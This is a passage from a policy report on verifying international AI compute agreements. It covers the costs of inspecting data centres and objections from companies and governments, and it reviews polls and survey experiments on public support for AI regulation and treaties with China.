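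A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 H100s gives some idea of the costs in between. At Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 each, the chips alone are worth $3 billion. Suppose ten inspectors work there permanently at $300,000 a year each, and the verifier needs another 1,000 chips to rerun a sample of the data centre's work.

| Item | Cost | Compared with the chips' value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten permanent inspectors | $3 million a year | 0.1% |
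| Stopping every chip for one day, at $2 an hour each | $4.8 million | 0.16% |
| 1,000 chips for repeating work | $30 million | 1% |
| Replacing every chip | $3 billion | 100% |

One lost day of work would cost a company more than a year of inspectors, so it should care more about whether inspectors interrupt its work than about how many come. Under the strictest proposals, the interruption could be long. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which operators switch off hardware whose use nobody can verify, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. A company that followed every rule could still lose a great deal of money because the inspectors' equipment didn't work well enough.

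The reports say little about who would pay under a treaty. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald favour checks by exporters and private auditors because the responsible American agency is short of staff and money. Companies would then bear much of the cost, at least initially. If governments paid instead, legislatures would have to approve the spending.

### Objections about profit and control

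Better engineering could answer several of the companies' complaints. A trusted cluster might protect a model from theft, sampling could keep visits short, and more accurate records would reduce false accusations. Inspection does not necessarily reveal a company's model, but companies would be right to say that nobody has yet shown them a safe way to inspect large training runs.

Better inspection technology wouldn't resolve objections to the limit itself. If a treaty forbids a profitable model, the company can't sell it, even if inspectors learn none of its secrets. More effective inspection would increase the company's loss by making it harder for the company and its competitors to break the rule. A company that believed its rivals would otherwise cheat might welcome that, but one that expected to win an unrestricted race would have reason to oppose the most effective equipment most strongly.

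Ansari concludes that the privacy and sovereignty objections to hardware controls can't be resolved "through better engineering alone". His clearest example is a chip that stops working unless some authority keeps renewing its licence. Most leading chips come from American designers, so other countries would be giving the US government a way to switch off their data centres. The IAEA has no such power over nuclear plants. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but they haven't worked out the details.

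Negotiators could remove part of this objection by giving inspectors no way to shut down a company's computers. Inspectors could still establish that a company broke a rule, and governments would decide what to do about it, as they do under nuclear safeguards. The agreement would be harder to enforce quickly, but its opponents could no longer say that a foreign official might turn off a hospital's AI system.

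Governments or large companies could still misuse the information. Ansari warns that a registry of chips could help an oppressive government and that established AI companies might influence the rules to hold back newcomers. Limiting checks to very large data centres would protect most small users, but it wouldn't protect a large company from its own government. Countries with few chips would have little say in how the system worked.

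Trials could help separate these objections from the fear of theft. Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes in which skilled attackers try to defeat the equipment. Research money has been scarce. They list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of device, which is less than the cost of a day's lost work at the hypothetical data centre above. A laboratory could run a trial itself by putting an old model in a trusted cluster and paying experts to steal it. Even if the experts failed, the laboratory could reasonably doubt that they were as skilled as a foreign intelligence service.

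## Surveys and experiments: what the public will accept

Even a safe inspection system would need approval from legislators, who pay some attention to what voters want. American polls show large majorities in favour of AI safety rules. They provide much less evidence about support for international agreements, and no published survey seems to have asked people whether they would let foreign inspectors into their country's data centres.

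### What each method can show

Pollsters ask a sample of people the same question and count the answers. With about 1,000 respondents, the result is usually within three or four percentage points of what they would get by asking the whole population. A poll like this can't show what would change people's minds.

A survey experiment can show how information affects support for a policy, because it gives randomly chosen groups different information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of one group support an AI treaty, but only 55 percent do in a second group that read the treaty would cost each household $20 a month. The groups were chosen at random, so reading about the cost probably explains the 15-point difference.

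A conjoint experiment tests several features at once. Respondents choose between two proposals whose features a computer picks at random. One treaty might be cheap and rely on foreign inspectors, while the other is expensive and relies on domestic ones. After thousands of choices, researchers can compare how often people chose treaties with each kind of inspector, averaging over the other features. If people chose 44 percent of the treaties with foreign inspectors and 56 percent of those with domestic ones, foreign inspectors lower a treaty's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points.

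Respondents in a conjoint have to pick one treaty even if they dislike both, so if they picked the treaty with domestic inspectors 56 percent of the time, that wouldn't mean 56 percent of people support it. Conjoints are therefore better at showing which version of an agreement is more popular than whether any version would win a majority.

### Cost and monitoring in climate agreements

*Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports a large conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The hypothetical climate agreements varied in their monthly cost to households, how countries shared the costs, how many countries took part, the penalty for missing targets, and who monitored compliance.

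Higher costs reduced support in all four countries, and wider participation increased it. People also preferred a small penalty for missing targets to no penalty. It mattered less whether the monitor was their own government or an outside body. In the United States, a more attractive design raised support from 29 percent to 47 percent, still short of a majority. HuffPost's *How Can Countries Make Progress on Global Climate Policy?* points out that whether better design can produce a majority depends on initial support, which was lower among Americans than Europeans.

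Household bills would probably matter less for an AI treaty than for a climate treaty. If inspections cost the American government $3 billion a year, that would average about $2 a month for each of roughly 130 million households. Voters might worry more about jobs or about falling behind China. The monitoring result is also hard to apply to AI, because checking a country's emissions doesn't usually require letting foreign inspectors into a private company's most secret facilities.

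### Hawks, doves and arms control

Richard Nixon, a well-known anti-communist, visited China in 1972, and political scientists still argue about whether a less hawkish president could have done it. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that hawks have an advantage in arms control because voters suspect that a dovish president would sign almost any treaty. They also argue that a dove can overcome this by getting well-informed legislators to endorse the deal.

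Suppose, as an invented example, that voters think a treaty is equally likely to be good or bad for the country. A hawkish president would sign 90 percent of good treaties and 10 percent of bad ones, while a dovish president would sign 95 percent of good ones and 70 percent of bad ones. Voters can be 90 percent confident that the treaty is good if the hawk signs it, but only 58 percent confident (0.95 ÷ 1.65) if the dove does. If a senator as choosy as the hawkish president then endorses the dove's treaty, their confidence rises to about 92 percent.

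The senator's endorsement is valuable, so the senator can ask for something in return, which is the "premium" of the title. A dove's disadvantage may therefore appear in the concessions needed to win votes rather than in the polls. President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking approval of the New START treaty with Russia. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26 in December 2010, though Jon Kyl, who had pushed hardest for the money, voted no.

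The hawks' advantage can't be measured precisely from cases like this, because presidents also differ in their party, their timing and the treaties they negotiate. If the same advantage holds for AI, a president with a reputation for being tough on China could win support for inspections more easily than one without it. That helps only if the president wants inspections, and President Trump has mostly opposed international limits.

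### Support for AI rules in general

Most Americans favour regulating AI. In September 2026, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

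The parties differ less over whether the government should do more about AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,320 people in June and July, 68 percent thought the government had done too little, including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. The Republican figure was 53 percent in the previous survey, in February and March.

Some polls come from groups that want more regulation, so their wording deserves more suspicion. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight different ways. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support ranged from 59 to 78 percent, a majority under every wording. That is fairly reassuring, although the institute chose all eight wordings.

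More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 14 percent chose the current pace and 5 percent a faster one, according to Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A pause like the one Greg Casar proposes would therefore start with far less support than safety standards, though some people who prefer a slowdown might accept a short pause.

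### When China might gain

Opponents of AI limits often say that limits would benefit China, so several pollsters have put this argument to voters. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 voters, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll.

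| Poll | What people weighed up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico (Goddard), September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk, and potentially falling behind | Split |
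| Quinnipiac (Elbalad), September 2026 | Safety, or staying ahead in innovation | 81% safety |

The Politico and Quinnipiac polls came out two weeks apart, so the difference between them probably comes from their wording rather than a sudden change in opinion. Few people will say they are against being careful or would put innovation ahead of safety. It is harder to accept that the country might fall behind, and Politico found people split on this even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

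Party matters more once the question mentions other countries. Goddard reports that Trump's voters were particularly likely to give high priority to keeping the American lead. In the Change Research survey, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more Republicans wanted it than did not, even at the risk of losing the lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, reports that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

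Pew also found that only 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead. Most experts would probably disagree with the 36 percent. People who think the United States has already lost its lead have less reason to oppose limits for the sake of protecting it, so a campaign that convinced them America was ahead could make them less willing to slow down.

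In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, the share of respondents who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, but only to 33 percent. The same people answered twice and there was no control group, so some may have given the answer they thought the pollster wanted.

These questions are about the United States slowing down. A treaty would restrict China too, but that reassures only people who expect China to comply. In the New Majority survey, 74 percent of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an agreement limiting AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. People who distrust China might well want inspectors in Chinese data centres but object to them in American ones. A reciprocal treaty would put inspectors in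 both countries, and no study has tested how voters would react to that.

### International agreements, inspectors and shared projects

The most useful experiment on international AI rules is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

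Safety was the most popular feature. Across the seven countries, people were about 12 points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as large.

Respondents in Germany, Britain, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This is awkward for supporters of a treaty, which would need China and the United States most. But Americans judged more than 36,000 proposals in total, enough to reveal a strong preference if they had one, so on average they seem nearly indifferent rather than hostile to international rules.

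Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether their country should cooperate on global problems even if it reduced national sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed had little preference for either level. But respondents were told only that the rules would apply "at the international level", with no mention of an inspector, a cost or anything China might gain. Any of these could turn the second group's indifference into opposition, so the finding offers treaty supporters limited encouragement.

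The Chinese results call for some caution, because people in an authoritarian country may hesitate to criticise their government's approach and online panels tend to miss people with less education. Weighting the answers can correct for only some of this. Public opinion also has less influence on ratification in China, where voters can't remove the leadership.

The strongest apparent support for a deal with China comes from the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters for ARI about President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, and 77 percent were in favour and 9 percent opposed. However, Morning Consult told respondents that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", and that this would stop terrorists from misusing AI and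 let America set the global standard. The question mentioned no American concession. The result shows that Republicans like the idea of Trump winning a negotiation, but it is poor evidence that they would accept limits on American companies.

In the same survey, about 85 percent supported independent audits of advanced AI companies. The question didn't specify who would appoint the auditors or which country they would come from. A Republican who imagined an American accounting firm might answer differently if the auditor were a Chinese official.

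Another poll, reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, came closer to asking about worldwide limits. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 50 percent of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted to build one as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The more cautious option still has the United States enforcing the rules on everyone else, so this poll doesn't test support for reciprocal inspection either.

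*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China, Germany and the United States, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military uses. Perhaps they wanted protection from other countries' systems. This could be a problem for a treaty that covers armed forces, because its supporters can't assume that everyone who worries about AI will back it.

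There is even less evidence on shared compute. No published poll seems to have asked Europeans whether they would pay for an AI gigafactory in another country, or Americans whether they would share a data centre with allies. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found most Americans sceptical of sharing technology with China. That suggests a joint American and Chinese facility would be unpopular, but it is weak evidence of how people would view a supercomputer shared among European countries, like LUMI.

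### Can public support overcome organised opposition?

Someone can tell Quinnipiac that AI should slow down without losing a job, paying a higher tax or waiting longer for a useful product. A slowdown would cause real losses for chipmakers and laboratories, and Olson's reasoning explains why a few of them can organise more easily than millions of mildly supportive voters.

AI is also rarely the issue people care about most. Puck (2026) found in a July 2026 survey that 2 percent of voters named AI as the country's most important issue and another 2 percent named it as the second most important. AI appeared far more important to voters in the NBC exit poll in November. The campaign may have raised their interest, but the two questions also differ a lot, and a voter can be angry about a local data centre and still put the cost of living first.

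Legislators have reason to care about how strongly people feel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of a senator's voters support an inspection treaty and 40 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would change their vote over it, a senator who backs the treaty gains 1.2 percent of voters and loses 4 percent. The senator would lose votes overall by following the majority, even before counting donations from companies that oppose the treaty.

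In 1999, polls found that roughly four in five Americans supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate defeated it. Most voters weren't following the debate closely, and the senators who opposed the treaty didn't seem to fear a backlash.

Majorities can also shrink when a campaign begins. The New Majority survey found a 14-point shift on a different question. If opponents of an AI treaty could reduce its support by the same amount, 59 percent support would fall to 45 percent, while 86 percent would fall only to 72 percent. Supporters could campaign too, with some advantage, because 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those leaders may therefore be unconvincing when they argue against inspection in public, though they could still be very persuasive in a private meeting with a committee chair.

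Public support probably helps most by making a treaty politically safe to support for politicians who already want one. It could also matter a great deal after a serious accident, when more people would pay attention. At the current level of public interest, it seems unlikely to pressure an unwilling Senate minority into voting for a treaty.

### Voters are not firms or regions

Surveys can't measure the opposition of the companies that would matter most. There are too few leading chipmakers and laboratories to sample, and their executives know that a published answer could affect negotiations. The evidence on companies comes from their lobbying, public statements and what they have agreed to, and it isn't directly comparable to a percentage of voters.

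Surveys can show whether employees share their industry's interests. In *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017) matched people's jobs with pollution data for their industries and found that people in heavily polluting industries were about 7 percentage points less supportive of climate cooperation than people in cleaner ones. This gap is modest given how hard some of those industries have lobbied. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference in support for regulating AI between broad occupational groups, but they didn't separate out people who work for AI companies.

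National polls are also poor at detecting opposition in a particular place. A town of 20,000 people that might host a shared data centre would, on average, supply fewer than one respondent to a national sample of 1,000, so it could strongly oppose the project without affecting the national result. Measuring that opposition would require a survey of the town itself, preferably a conjoint experiment that varied the jobs, the electricity use and the share of computing time going to foreign users.
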